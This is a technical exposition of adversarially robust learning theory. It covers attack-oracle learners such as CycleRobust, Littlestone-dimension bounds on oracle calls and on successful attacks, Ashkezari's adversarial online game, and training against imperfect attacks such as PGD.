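Theorem 4 of the 2021 paper removes the factor by going back to the realizable setting. The learner looks for the largest subsample on which some predictor in H makes no robust errors, and trains the realizable algorithm on it. If the best predictor makes robust errors on 100 of 10,000 examples, this subsample has at least 9,900 examples. The resulting vote is robust on all of them, so it also makes at most 100 robust errors on the full sample. A compression argument then extends this to new examples. The robust risk is at most R* + ε for

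m = O( (q/ε²)·log²(q/ε) + (1/ε²)·log(1/δ) ), where q = d·d*²·log² d*

The number of examples needed does not depend on lit(H), but the learner runs CycleRobust on all 2^m subsamples, and 2^m has 302 digits when m is only 1,000. The learner can stop a run after more than lit(H) corrections, since that many corrections prove that the subsample is not realizable. The paper gives a total of 2^m·lit(H) calls, which leaves out a factor of about m for the calls within each pass.

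When U is known, a single call to RERM replaces the search, because the examples on which its output is robustly correct form the largest realizable subsample. Montasser's 2026 agnostic algorithm begins with this call. Hanneke and Shaeiri, whose agnostic rate of about d/ε² examples is optimal, also use RERM on subsamples that no predictor fits perfectly. They note that the general reduction in *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (2021) would also work with their realizable learner, but would add logarithmic factors. An attack oracle can't minimize robust errors as efficiently when some are unavoidable. CycleRobust can replace RERM only when some predictor makes no robust errors.

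Collecting perturbations and running ordinary ERM on them is not a safe substitute. Ahmadi and colleagues give an example with 100 positive and 100 negative examples, each with 100 perturbations. For 99 of the positive examples, one perturbation lies at 0, and for one negative example all 100 do. The learner can label every other point correctly, so it only has to choose a label for 0. ERM chooses − because that mislabels 99 perturbations instead of 100. But those 99 perturbations belong to different examples, so ERM makes 99 robust errors, while choosing + would cause only one. Weighted Majority avoids this problem by counting at most one perturbation per example.

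However, the 2^m calls have not been proven necessary. RLUA only runs CycleRobust on sequences of n examples, where n depends on d and d* but not on ε. The learner can first run CycleRobust on all m^n sequences and record which runs exceed the limit on corrections. It can then find, without calling the oracle again, the largest subsample that contains none of the failed sequences. This subsample is at least as large as the largest realizable one, and RLUA's proof still applies to it. The total number of calls is then a power of m whose exponent depends only on d and d*. Finding this subsample may still take exponential time.

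### A learned threshold in place of the majority

If a dependence on lit(H) is acceptable, a learner can avoid both the factor 2 and the search with the learned threshold that Hanneke and Shaeiri use for a known U. This threshold also works with an attack oracle.

Suppose that 10% of all examples are positive but have a perturbation that predictors with 51% of the weight label −. Another 10% are negative but have a perturbation that predictors with 51% of the weight label +. A weighted majority vote makes robust errors on exactly these examples, so its robust error is 20%. If the learner instead predicts + only when predictors with at least 60% of the weight do, it gets the negative examples right and the error falls to 10%.

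The general argument uses, for each example, the largest share of the weight that is wrong at any one perturbation. A threshold drawn at random between 0 and 1 fails on the example with probability equal to that share. The average robust risk over all thresholds therefore equals the average share, and the best threshold's robust risk is no higher.

It remains to keep the average share close to R*. The oracle accepts any predictor, so the learner can submit the vote with different thresholds and find a nearly worst perturbation by binary search, in about log₂(1/ε) calls. It does this for every example, even if the majority is right, and lowers the weight of the experts that mislabel the perturbation. If a share p of the weight is wrong, the total weight falls by the fraction γ·p. The earlier calculation then bounds the sum of these shares by

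OPT + 2·√(OPT·ln N)

For N = 1,024 and OPT = 100, this bound is about 153, half of the earlier one. The learner averages the experts' shares over all rounds and picks the threshold on fresh examples, again by binary search with the oracle. Simulated experts extend the method to infinite classes. The final predictor has robust risk at most R* + ε. The method needs about as many examples as in Theorem 3 and O(m·log(1/ε)) oracle calls.

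The table omits constants, logarithms and the dependence on δ.

| Method | Robust risk | Examples (m) | Oracle calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Majority (Theorem 3) | 2R* + ε | lit(H)/ε² | m² as published, m in a single pass |
| Largest realizable subsample (Theorem 4) | R* + ε | d·d*²/ε² | 2^m·lit(H) as published |
| Weighted vote with a learned threshold | R* + ε | lit(H)/ε² | m |

Theorem 4 still has one advantage when the class has a large Littlestone dimension. For cuts on a row of 2^1000 points, the bound on the number of examples for the learned threshold is proportional to 1,000/ε², while the bound in Theorem 4 does not depend on the row's length.

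## How many oracle calls are unavoidable?

Every known general algorithm for an unknown U has a bound on oracle calls that grows with the Littlestone dimension. Montasser and colleagues used the hidden cut to prove that some such growth is unavoidable, even for a learner that knows the clean distribution D exactly.

### One bit per call

In the row of 1,024 points, the attacker can turn point 1 into any point up to the hidden cut c, and point 1,024 into any point after c. The learner has to find c among 1,023 candidates. Every other point has only itself as a perturbation, whatever c is, so queries about those points don't help the learner find c.

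Suppose the oracle always returns the mislabelled perturbation nearest to the clean point. The learner submits a predictor g with (1, +). Let a be the first point in the row that g labels −. If a ≤ c, the oracle returns a. Otherwise g labels every point from 1 to c correctly, and the oracle certifies g. The learner can work out a before the call, so it learns only whether c is at least a. With (1,024, −), the oracle can return only the last point b that g labels +, so the learner learns only whether c is smaller than b. Each call therefore yields at most one bit about c.

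For the same reason, predictors that are not cuts do not help. With (1, +), the oracle's answer depends only on where g's first − is, not on how g labels the points after it. For example, the predictor that labels everything − mislabels all the points from 1 to c, but the oracle returns the nearest of them, point 1, which the learner already knew should be +. An oracle that returned the farthest would reveal the hidden cut in a single call. The lower bound therefore depends on the oracle returning the nearest mislabeled point, which the model allows.

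The rest is counting. A deterministic learner that makes at most T calls can receive at most 2^T different sequences of answers, so it has at most 2^T possible outputs. Each output is right for at most one hidden cut. To succeed for every cut, the learner needs

2^T ≥ 1,023, and so T ≥ 10

Randomizing the learner doesn't change much. If c is uniformly random, the learner finds it after T calls with probability at most 2^T/1,023, whatever its coin tosses. This bound is about 3% for five calls and just over 50% for nine.

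Ten calls are also enough, because the learner can start by submitting cut 511 with (1, +) and then halve the remaining range with every call.

### From a row of points to every class

A class with threshold dimension k contains k predictors that behave like cuts on some k points x₁, …, x_k, so the same construction works inside it. The clean examples are (x₁, +) and (x_k, −), and the attacker never leaves the k points, so it doesn't matter how the predictors label the rest of the input space. Theorem 5 of the 2021 paper states that for every class there is a distribution D such that, for any learner, some perturbation set and some perfect attack oracle force at least

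½ · log₂(k − 1)

calls. Some predictor in H has zero robust risk in this construction, so the bound holds in the realizable setting and therefore also in the agnostic one.

The counting argument gives log₂(k − 1), twice the published bound. The published proof tracks how many candidates remain possible and uses the fact that a call leaves at least a quarter of them on average. That quarter can be replaced by a half, because if an answer splits equally likely candidates into shares p and 1 − p, the expected share that remains is p² + (1 − p)², which is at least 1/2.

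To bring in the Littlestone dimension, Montasser and colleagues use the inequality k ≥ ⌊log₂ lit(H)⌋, which they credit to Shelah, Hodges, and Alon and colleagues. Alon and colleagues had used it in 2019 to prove that every class that is learnable with a privacy guarantee for the training data is also learnable online. Substituting it into Theorem 5 gives Corollary 6, which states that every class needs at least order

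log log lit(H)

calls. This function grows extremely slowly. Even with the stronger constant, a class with Littlestone dimension 1,002 is certain to need only three calls. To guarantee ten in this way, the Littlestone dimension must reach 2^514, a number with 155 digits.

Learning a cut requires far more oracle calls than the general bound guarantees. A row of N points has threshold dimension N and Littlestone dimension ⌊log₂ N⌋, so the required log₂(N − 1) calls are about lit(H) (Corollary 7). The row of 2^1000 points requires 1,000 calls, although its VC dimension is 1. Montasser and colleagues use the same hidden cut to prove a lower bound on the number of successful attacks on a released predictor.

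### Which classes are learnable with an attack oracle

Corollary 6 gives a weak lower bound on the number of calls, but it is enough to determine which classes are learnable. If the Littlestone dimension lit(H) is finite, CycleRobust learns H in the realizable setting with a finite number of examples and calls. If lit(H) is infinite, H contains threshold functions on arbitrarily long sequences of points. For any limit T on the number of calls, some sequence has more than 2^T + 1 points, and T calls are not enough to identify every possible threshold on it. A class is therefore learnable with a perfect attack oracle exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite, which is also the condition for online learning.

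More clean data cannot relax this condition, because D is the same for every hidden cut. All the missing information has to come from the oracle, and each answer may carry as little as one bit.

Threshold classifiers on the real line show how much the learner loses by not knowing U. They have VC dimension 1, so when U is known, the optimal bound of Hanneke and Shaeiri makes them about as easy to learn as any class can be. When the learner has only an attack oracle instead of U, no finite number of examples and oracle calls is enough.

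*Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* gives an example in which the learner knows the shape of the perturbation sets. The clean examples are −3 with label + and 3 with label −, each with probability 1/2. The attacker can move any point at or below 0 by at most a, and any point above 0 by at most b, where a and b are unknown. Suppose the learner also knows that a + b = 6, so that the two perturbation sets meet at −3 + a, and that the meeting point belongs to only one of them. Only a is then unknown, but the learner still cannot find it with any finite number of oracle calls.

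The counting argument must change here because a nearest mislabelled point may not exist. If the learner submits a cut at 0 and the hidden cut is at 1, the mislabelled perturbations of −3 come arbitrarily close to 0 without reaching it. For each query, the oracle can instead fix a sequence of mislabelled points whose distances from the clean point approach the smallest possible distance, and return the first one that the attacker can reach. Each call then has countably many possible answers, so the learner has countably many possible outputs after any fixed number of calls. The real numbers are uncountable, so if the hidden cut is uniformly random between −3 and 3, the learner finds it with probability zero. Stronger restrictions on the perturbations, or permission to abstain, can make such classes learnable again.

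The impossibility also depends on unlimited precision. If positions are 64-bit numbers, there are at most 2^64 of them, and binary search finds the cut in 64 calls.

Halfspaces have the same problem, because a halfspace in two dimensions can split a line at any point. If the coordinates have b bits, the line can contain about 2^b points, so a learner may need about b oracle calls. The number of calls must therefore depend on b for any halfspace algorithm, as it does in the bound for the ellipsoid method.

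### Calls forced by shattered points

Some classes contain problems harder than the hidden cut. For example, the class of all labellings of 1,002 points has threshold dimension 1,002, because a row of cuts cannot be longer than the number of points. The hidden cut therefore forces only ten calls, but an elementary argument shows that 1,000 are unavoidable.

Suppose H can label some d points in every possible way. Let two of them be the clean examples, one labeled + and one labeled −, each drawn with probability 1/2. Each of the other d − 2 points is a perturbation of exactly one of the two clean points, but the learner does not know which. Whatever the arrangement, some predictor in H labels all d points correctly, so the setting is realizable. A predictor that mislabels any of the d points has robust risk of at least 1/2.

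Let an opponent answer the oracle calls and assign the d − 2 points only when it has to. Suppose the learner submits a predictor g with the + example.

1. If g mislabels the clean point, or a point already assigned to it, the opponent returns that point. The learner finds out nothing new.
2. Otherwise, if g labels some unassigned point −, the opponent assigns one such point to the + example and returns it.
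3. Otherwise, g labels every unassigned point +, and the opponent certifies g. The certificate remains valid wherever those points end up.

Calls with the − example work the same way with the labels swapped. Each call settles at most one point, so after fewer than d − 2 calls at least one point is unassigned. The learner's final predictor labels that point, and the opponent then assigns it to the clean example with the other label. The learner therefore needs at least d − 2 calls.

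The model requires the oracle to be a fixed function, but this opponent chooses its answers during the run. This makes no difference if the learner is deterministic, because the opponent can simulate the whole run in advance, giving repeated queries the same answer, and then fix the perturbation sets and the oracle to match those answers.

A randomized learner also needs a number of calls that grows in proportion to d. If the points are assigned by fair coin tosses, and the oracle checks them in a fixed order and returns the first mislabelled one, then each point it checks ends the search with probability 1/2. A call therefore reveals the assignments of at most two points on average.

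For any class, a deterministic learner therefore needs at least max(d − 2, log₂(k − 1)) calls. For the class of all labellings, lit(H) equals d, so the shattering argument gives a lower bound of order lit(H), while Theorem 5 gives only one of order log lit(H).

### A class that needs far fewer calls than lit(H)

Cuts and the class of all labellings both need on the order of lit(H) calls, but for different reasons. Montasser and colleagues asked whether every class needs that many, or whether another complexity measure determines the number. Their summary of results lists the lower bound without restricting it to particular classes, but they prove it only for cuts. Montasser's thesis restates the lower bounds unchanged, and his 2026 improvement concerns only the upper bound.

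A class can have a very large Littlestone dimension and still need few oracle calls, as the following example shows.

H contains one predictor for each root-to-leaf path in a complete binary tree of depth L. Each internal node holds a different point and has a + branch and a − branch below it. The predictor for a path labels each point on it with the sign of the branch the path takes there, and labels all other points −. H shatters this tree, so lit(H) is at least L. It cannot be larger, because H has only 2^L members.

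The VC dimension is 1 because no two points can receive all four combinations of labels. If one point lies below another on the upper point's + branch, no predictor labels the upper point − and the lower one +. If it lies on the upper point's − branch, no predictor labels both +. If neither point lies below the other, no path contains both, so no predictor labels both +.

In the realizable setting, some target predictor in H has zero robust risk, and all the perturbations of + examples lie on its path. The learner only has to find the deepest of them. Let f_j be the predictor that labels a point − if its depth is at least j and + otherwise. Given f_j and a + example, the oracle must return a perturbation at depth at least j or certify that none exists. The learner can therefore use binary search over j to find the deepest perturbation of an example in at most ⌈log₂(L + 1)⌉ calls.

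After the learner has searched all the + examples in the sample, let z be the deepest point it has found. It outputs the predictor whose path leads to z, takes the + branch there and then only − branches. (If the sample has no + examples, it outputs the predictor that labels everything −.) This predictor assigns + only to z and to the points above z that the target labels +. It is therefore correct on all − examples, and it makes a robust error on a + example only if that example has a perturbation deeper than z.

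These errors are nested, as they were for cuts. If the robust risk is above ε, the sample contains no examples from a set of + examples whose total probability is above ε, which happens with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. For ε = δ = 0.05, 59 examples are enough. If L is one million, each example needs at most 20 calls, so the learner makes at most 1,180 calls, even though the Littlestone dimension is one million.

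The online learner has a harder task because its opponent chooses the order of the points. The opponent starts at the root and moves down one level at a time, so each mistake reveals a single branch. With an attack oracle, the learner can submit a predictor that is wrong only at deep points. The oracle must then return a deep point, whose position in the tree reveals every branch above it.

For fixed ε and δ, Theorem 5 gives the right order of growth for this class. The class has threshold dimension at most L, because a predictor labels only points on its path +, and each path has L points. The dimension is exactly L, because the predictors act as thresholds on the L points of the path that always takes the + branch. The lower and upper bounds therefore both grow with log L, which equals log lit(H).

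The table compares three classes with the same Littlestone dimension, 1,002.

| Class | VC dimension | Threshold dimension | Calls forced by a hidden cut | Calls forced by shattered points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts on 2^1002 positions | 1 | 2^1002 | 1,002 | 0 |
| All labellings of 1,002 points | 1,002 | 1,002 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Paths in a tree of depth 1,002 | 1 | 1,002 | 10 | 0 |

The Littlestone dimension determines whether a class is learnable with a perfect attack oracle, but not how many calls it takes. The best upper bounds for a general class are still proportional to lit(H) or slightly worse, and some also depend on d and d*. Cuts rule out a better upper bound in terms of lit(H) alone, and the tree class rules out a lower bound of order lit(H) that holds for every class. The tree class does not show whether as few as log log lit(H) calls can be enough for some class.

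A measure that determines the number of calls would have to be about log₂ N for N cuts, about d for all labellings of d points, and about log₂ L for the tree class. The sum of the VC dimension and the logarithm of the threshold dimension fits all three. But three examples are weak evidence, and a proof would need an algorithm that achieves this number for every class.

Montasser and colleagues also suggested looking for bounds that depend on the perturbation set U. All the lower bounds here are for a U chosen to be as hard as possible for the class, and learning about an attacker with fewer options may take far fewer oracle calls.

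## How many attacks must succeed before a learner stops being fooled?

An oracle call during training uses only computing time, but a successful attack on a released predictor is a real error, such as a misread road sign. Montasser and colleagues therefore count only successful attacks in their game with a live attacker. In each round, the attacker sees the current predictor and a fresh random example (x, y) from D, and shows the learner some z from U(x). The learner predicts the label of z without seeing x, then finds out y and may update its predictor.

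The rounds never end, and the question is how many attacks succeed in total. The setting is realizable.

### At most lit(H) successes

Any online learner with a mistake bound of M can be successfully attacked at most M times, whatever D, U and the attacker are. For the Standard Optimal Algorithm, M is lit(H).

The proof is the same as for CycleRobust's corrections. With probability 1, the robust predictor in H agrees with every pair (z, y) that the learner sees, so each successful attack is a mistake in an ordinary online learning game. The argument doesn't depend on U or the training sample, so the learner can start without any data. It also holds even if the attacker changes methods at any time.

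The bound can be small even for an infinite class. Suppose each predictor labels one real number + and all others −. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* notes that this class has Littlestone dimension 1. The learner starts by labelling everything −, so the first successful attack must reveal the + point. The learner then knows the correct predictor, so no later attack can succeed.

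In the example with the hidden cut at 700, CycleRobust needed seven corrections. If a live attacker shows the same points, it succeeds seven times, and after that nothing can fool the learner. Each success requires one particular clean example, which comes up with probability 1/2 in each round, so the seven successes take 14 rounds on average.

The learner does not find out that the attacks are over, because it still has seven candidates and no oracle certifies cut 700. The attacker could also have stopped after three successes, shown unaltered inputs for a year, and then started again. Even if the attacker takes every opportunity, the next success takes a million rounds on average when only one clean example in a million has a perturbation that fools the current predictor. A long period without successful attacks is evidence about future attacks only if the attacker keeps behaving the same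 way.

The bound also depends on the learner getting feedback promptly. If the true label arrives 100 rounds late, the attacker can keep using the same perturbation until then.

### How many successes an attacker can force

Montasser and colleagues reuse the hidden cut to prove a lower bound. For every class with threshold dimension k, there is a distribution D such that, for any learner, some perturbation set and attacker achieve at least ½·log₂(k − 1) successful attacks, even if the learner knows D exactly.

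The published proof carries over the lower bound on oracle calls to successful attacks, but a call that ends in a certificate is not a successful attack. A learner that can choose its examples can find a hidden cut with at most one error. It submits cut 1,022 with point 1, then cut 1,021, and so on. The oracle certifies each cut until the learner submits the one just below the hidden cut.

The random clean examples rule out this strategy in the live game. Every wrong predictor has robust risk of at least 1/2, so a diligent attacker succeeds with at least that probability in every round until the learner finds the cut. Like the oracle, an attacker that always shows the mislabelled point nearest to the clean one reveals at most one bit per round, so the learner has found a random cut after t rounds with probability at most 2^t/1,023. Summing the probability that the learner is still wrong over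 all rounds gives an average of at least nine wrong rounds, and so at least 4.5 successful attacks. In general, this argument gives a lower bound of ½·log₂(k − 1) − ½, which is half an attack less than the published bound.

For cuts, the upper and lower bounds are therefore close. On the row of 2^1000 points, an attacker can force about 500 successes, and the Standard Optimal Algorithm allows at most 1,000. More clean data cannot help, since the lower bound already assumes that the learner knows D.

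For a general class, the published bounds are much further apart. The lower bound is of order log log lit(H) and the upper bound is of order lit(H), which is a doubly exponential gap, although the paper's introduction mentions a possible exponential one. For example, a class with Littlestone dimension 65,536 is only certain to have a threshold dimension of at least 16, which gives a lower bound of less than two successful attacks. Montasser and colleagues asked whether every class needs order lit(H) successes, and whether more clean data could reduce the number for some classes. Montasser left the gap open in his 2023 thesis.

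A mistake tree gives a much stronger lower bound if the attacker can remember earlier rounds. The construction uses a tree of depth lit(H) that H shatters. A path through the tree takes the + edge from the root, then the − edge, and a fair coin toss decides the edge at every later node. The first two points on the path are the clean examples, labeled + and −, and the distribution D gives each probability 1/2. Every later point on the path is a perturbation of the clean example with the same label. Some predictor in H agrees with the whole path, so the setting is realizable. The learner may know D and the tree, but not the coin tosses.

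The attacker reveals the path from the top down. It shows the next point as soon as D delivers the clean example with the matching label, and until then it shows clean examples unaltered. In the first round in which the attacker is ready to show a new point, D delivers the matching example with probability 1/2. The learner's predictor is wrong at the new point with probability 1/2, because nothing the learner has seen depends on that coin toss. Each of the lit(H) − 2 later points therefore leads to a success with probability at least 1/4, and on average the attacker achieves at least

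(lit(H) − 2) / 4

successes. (An attacker without memory can do about as well by picking points on the path at random, the deeper ones far more rarely.) The best possible bound that holds for all distributions is therefore proportional to lit(H) for every class, and additional clean data can improve it by no more than a constant factor.

A learner can thus need far more successful attacks from a live attacker than calls to an oracle. For the class of paths in a tree of depth one million, 1,180 oracle calls are enough for ε = δ = 0.05, but a live attacker can force about 250,000 successes. This is because the learner can force the oracle to return deep points, while a live attacker can reveal the path one point at a time.

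### When the adversary also chooses the clean inputs

Ashkezari studies a game without a distribution. In each round, the adversary shows the learner a perturbed input z, and the learner predicts its label. The adversary then reveals a clean input x with z in U(x), together with its true label y. It may choose x and y after seeing the prediction, as long as some predictor in H is robustly correct on all the examples it has revealed. The learner knows U, so from each revealed example it learns the correct label of every point in U(x).

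The best possible number of mistakes in this game equals the adversarial Littlestone dimension L_U(H), which is the depth of the deepest adversarial Littlestone tree that the class H shatters. Each node of such a tree holds a pair of clean inputs, x⁺ and x⁻, whose perturbation sets overlap, whereas a node of an ordinary mistake tree holds one point. The + edge means the clean input was x⁺ with label +, and the − edge means it was x⁻ with label −. H shatters the tree if, for every path, some predictor in H is robustly correct on all the examples along it.

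If U(x) contains only x, the two inputs in each pair must be the same, and L_U(H) is the ordinary Littlestone dimension, lit(H). For any other U, L_U(H) is at most lit(H), because replacing each pair with a perturbation that both inputs share turns the tree into an ordinary mistake tree that H shatters.

L_U(H) can be much smaller than lit(H). Suppose we divide the row of 1,024 points into 32 blocks of 32, and the attacker can move a point anywhere within its block. Every revealed example settles the label of a whole block. Every cut labels point 1 +, so the first block must be +, and 31 blocks remain to search. Repeatedly halving them gives L_U(H) = 5, compared with lit(H) = 10. If the attacker can turn any input into any other, a single example settles every label, so L_U(H) is at most 1 even if lit(H) is infinite.

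The adversary can force L_U(H) mistakes by walking down the deepest shattered tree, as in ordinary online learning. At each node, it shows a point z that lies in both U(x⁺) and U(x⁻), then reveals whichever of x⁺ and x⁻ has the label the learner did not predict.

### Comparing two clean inputs at a time

Showing that a learner can make at most L_U(H) mistakes is harder, because z may come from many clean inputs. If the attacker can shift a point by up to 100 positions, point 500 may come from any of the 201 points from 400 to 600. Ashkezari first solves an easier problem, the orientation game. The adversary shows the learner two clean inputs x⁺ and x⁻ with overlapping perturbation sets, and the learner predicts which one the adversary will reveal as the true example.

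A version of the Standard Optimal Algorithm plays this game optimally. It keeps the set V of predictors that are robustly correct on every example so far. It compares the predictors in V that label all of U(x⁺) with + against those that label all of U(x⁻) with −, and chooses the group with the larger adversarial Littlestone dimension. The proof of the ordinary mistake bound still works when the pair (x⁺, x⁻) replaces the single point at the root, so the algorithm makes at most L_U(H) mistakes.

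In the original game, the learner uses this algorithm to hold a tournament. When z arrives, it lists two groups of clean inputs that could have produced z:

- those that some remaining predictor robustly labels +
- those that some remaining predictor robustly labels −

The algorithm for the orientation game then compares every input in the + group with every input in the − group. All these pairs are allowed, because z lies in the perturbation sets of both inputs. If an input wins all its comparisons, the learner predicts the label of that input's group. The two groups cannot both have such an input, because each would have to beat the other. If neither group has one, the learner may predict either label.

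If the prediction is wrong, the true clean input x lost at least one comparison, since otherwise the learner would have predicted its label. In that comparison, the orientation algorithm chose the wrong input. The learner passes the pair and the correct answer to the algorithm, so every mistake in the original game is also a mistake in the orientation game, and the learner makes at most L_U(H) mistakes. Ashkezari proves the same equality for more than two labels, even infinitely many, by attaching two different labels to each pair.

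In the agnostic setting, no predictor has to be robustly correct on the whole sequence. The learner's regret is its number of mistakes minus the number of revealed examples on which the best predictor in H makes a robust error. Over T rounds, Ashkezari proves an upper bound on the optimal expected regret of order

√( T · L_U(H) · log T )

and a lower bound of order √( T·L_U(H) ). For the upper bound, the learner simulates one expert for every set of at most L_U(H) rounds, and each expert updates its predictor only in its own rounds. One of these experts does as well as a learner trained only on the examples that the best predictor gets robustly right, so it makes at most L_U(H) mistakes on those examples. There are about T^L_U(H) experts, and a standard randomized method for combining them adds a cost proportional to the square root of T times the logarithm of their number.

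The bound avoids the factor of 2 in the Weighted Majority theorem for attack oracles, because here the adversary has to choose z before the learner randomizes its prediction.

### A finite list of perturbation sets

Ashkezari also considers a learner that knows only that U belongs to a finite family G of candidates. It runs one expert per candidate, and each expert plays the game as if its candidate were the true U. The expert with the right candidate makes at most L mistakes, where L is the adversarial Littlestone dimension for the true U, but the others may make many more.

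If L* is the largest dimension for any candidate in G, a randomized learner makes at most

L* + O( √(L*·log|G|) + log|G| )

mistakes on average. This bound is useless if even one wrong candidate has infinite dimension. A second, deterministic method depends only on L. The learner follows the majority of the experts, removes every expert that makes a mistake, and starts again with all of them once none are left. The paper gives a bound of

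(L + 1) · log₂|G|

mistakes, which is 40 for L = 3 and 1,024 candidates.

The proof gives a slightly larger number than the published formula. Ten mistakes can reduce 1,024 experts to one, and an eleventh removes the last. The right expert makes at most three mistakes, so the learner runs out of experts at most three times, after up to 11 mistakes each time. The final phase can add ten more, for a total of 43. In general the bound is (L + 1)·log₂|G| + L. The published formula omits the final L, so it gives zero when G has only one member, although the adversary can force L mistakes.

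Weighted Majority does better than starting over. If the learner halves the weight of every expert that makes a mistake, the formula from the agnostic setting with η = ½ gives at most

2.41 · ( L + log₂|G| )

mistakes. That is 31 in the example, and the learner does not need to know L. The difference is larger for harder problems. With L = 100 and the same 1,024 candidates, the bound is 265 for Weighted Majority and 1,110 for the phases.

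### Two games with different feedback

The two games differ in what the adversary controls and in what the learner finds out.

| | Montasser and colleagues | Ashkezari |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the clean examples | Random draws from D | The adversary |
| What the learner knows about U | Nothing | U itself, or a finite list containing it |
| What the learner sees after predicting | The label y | The clean input x and the label y |
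| Upper bound on mistakes in the realizable setting | lit(H) | L_U(H) if the learner knows U |

Ashkezari's game has a stronger adversary but a better-informed learner, so a smaller bound in one game does not mean that game is easier. With the hidden cut at 700, a learner in the live game that knew both D and U would never be fooled, because it could work out the cut from the two perturbation sets. In Ashkezari's game, the adversary can force nine mistakes with the same U, even though the learner knows it. Points 2 to 1,023 have only themselves as perturbations, and the adversary can present them as clean inputs, which never happens under D, so the true cut can be almost anywhere.

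With the 32 blocks, however, knowing U lowers the bound from 10 to 5. A live learner cannot run the tournament behind this bound, because it is never told which clean inputs could have produced z or which one did.

Ashkezari asks whether a learner can succeed without seeing the clean input. It can if lit(H) is finite, because the Standard Optimal Algorithm needs only the pairs (z, y). The question is harder when only L_U(H) is finite.

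Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang (2024) solved a related problem in strategic classification, where people alter their data to get a favourable decision, as when loan applicants raise their credit scores without improving their finances. Their paper, *Strategic Littlestone Dimension*, represents the possible changes as a graph and assumes the learner sees only the altered data. If the learner knows the graph, the strategic Littlestone dimension equals the smallest number of mistakes a deterministic learner can guarantee in the realizable setting. They also prove bounds for a learner that knows only a family of possible graphs.

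Their learner sometimes sees the original data anyway, because applicants want a + whether or not it is correct. Applicants move to a point labelled + if they can reach one, and otherwise stay put. So if the learner wrongly rejects someone, it has seen that person's true data. If it wrongly accepts someone, the original could be any point from which the applicant could have moved to the observed one. An attacker who only wants to cause errors can alter both + and − examples, so a wrong rejection no longer guarantees that the learner has seen the original data.

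## What does training against an attack that can miss guarantee?

CycleRobust stops when a perfect oracle certifies that its predictor is robust on every training example. Real attack programs cannot certify this. For example, projected gradient descent (PGD) starts at a random point in the norm ball around a clean image and takes a fixed number of small steps in the direction that raises the predictor's loss, returning to the ball whenever a step leaves it. If PGD ends at an input that the predictor labels correctly, another starting point or more steps might still have led to one that it mislabels.

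Checking every possible input is infeasible. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. An attacker who may raise or lower each value by up to 8 levels out of 255 can choose from up to 17^3072 images, a number with 3,780 digits. Some methods can prove a network robust on a given image without trying every input, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) note in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that these methods do not always scale to large networks.

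Without certificates, the learner has to settle for a small err_A, the probability that its only attack program, A, fools its predictor on a fresh random example.

### The longest survivor

Montasser and colleagues achieve this with a technique that Stephen Gallant published in 1986. The learner outputs the first predictor that withstands enough attacks in a row.

1. Start a conservative online learner without any data, and let ĥ be its current predictor.
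2. Take a training example that has not come up before, and let A attack ĥ on it.
3. If A fools ĥ, give the altered input and its true label to the online learner, which updates ĥ, and set the count of survived attacks back to zero. Otherwise add one to the count.
4. When the count reaches k, stop and output ĥ.

The procedure must end, because any attacker can fool the Standard Optimal Algorithm at most lit(H) times in the realizable setting. The learner therefore uses at most lit(H) + 1 predictors.

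Consider the moment when the learner adopts one of these predictors, h. It depends only on examples that the learner has already used, so the next k examples are a fresh test. If err_A(h) is above ε, then h withstands all k attacks with probability at most (1 − ε)^k, which is at most e^(−εk). The probability that any of the predictors passes the test undeservedly is at most

(lit(H) + 1) · e^(−εk)

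and this is at most δ if

k ≥ (1/ε) · ln( (lit(H) + 1)/δ )

At most k − 1 failed attacks come before each successful one, so the learner makes at most k·(lit(H) + 1) calls to A. Each call uses one new example. This gives Theorem 12 of the 2021 paper, which states that

O( lit(H) · log(lit(H)/δ) / ε )

examples and equally many calls are enough.

For the 1,024 cuts, with lit(H) = 10 and ε = δ = 0.05, the run length is 20 · ln 220 ≈ 107.9. The learner therefore keeps the first predictor that survives 108 attacks in a row, which takes at most 11 · 108 = 1,188 attacks. The published algorithm mistakenly uses lit(H) instead of lit(H) + 1 in the run length, which gives 106. The guarantee still holds here, because the failure probability is at most 11 · 0.95^106, or about 0.048, which is below δ.

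With a perfect oracle, CycleRobust needed 695 examples and up to 7,645 calls for the same ε and δ. The longest survivor uses more examples and fewer calls because it never returns to an old example. If A is perfect, err_A equals the robust risk, and the guarantee is as strong as CycleRobust's.

The guarantee holds even though A's strength depends on its target, because A attacks the predictor that the learner would release. A may be randomized, but it must not change over time, because the guarantee would fail if A were weaker during training than after release.

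### An assumption the theorem needs

Theorem 12, as stated, assumes only that some predictor in H has zero error against A. The proof assumes that some predictor in H has zero robust risk, and the weaker assumption would not be enough.

Suppose that, on the row of 2^1000 points, A never fools one secret cut, which has zero error against A. Against every other predictor, A returns the mislabelled point nearest to the clean one, if there is one. Any other predictor labels some point − or labels everything +, so A fools it on at least one of the two clean examples, and its error is at least 1/2. The learner gets no information about the secret cut from A's answers unless it submits exactly that cut, so it would have to guess the cut among 2^1000 possibilities, even though lit(H) is only 1,000.

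The proof works if some predictor in H is correct at every point that A returns, no matter which predictor it attacks. That predictor in H may be wrong at perturbations that A never returns.

### The same perturbations, a better attacker

Suppose the hidden cut is 700 and the online learner uses halving, so it starts with cut 512. The attack program can move point 1 only as far as point 600, and point 1,024 only as far as point 801. The program finds that cut 512 mislabels point 513, and the learner moves on to cut 768. This cut is correct at every point the program can reach, so the next 108 attacks find no error, and no number of further attacks would find one.

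Yet points 701 to 768 are allowed perturbations of point 1,024, and cut 768 assigns + to all of them. Its error is 1/2 against a second attacker, who tries point 750.

A predictor that passes the test against A can still fail badly against an attacker who runs A repeatedly. Suppose that A tries one random point from U(x), and that the learner's predictor is cut 690. On point 1, A succeeds only if it picks one of the ten points from 691 to 700 out of 700, so err_A is 1/140, or about 0.7%. The predictor therefore passes the test with ε = 0.05. But an attacker who runs A 100 times on each example succeeds on point 1 about 76% of the time, which raises the error to 38%.

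### Why the bound in terms of the VC dimension does not carry over

RLUA, the 2021 boosting algorithm, runs CycleRobust on small groups of clean examples and combines the resulting predictors by vote. With a perfect oracle, the number of examples it needs therefore does not depend on the Littlestone dimension. Montasser and colleagues report that this approach fails with an imperfect attacker, and they leave open whether another approach would work.

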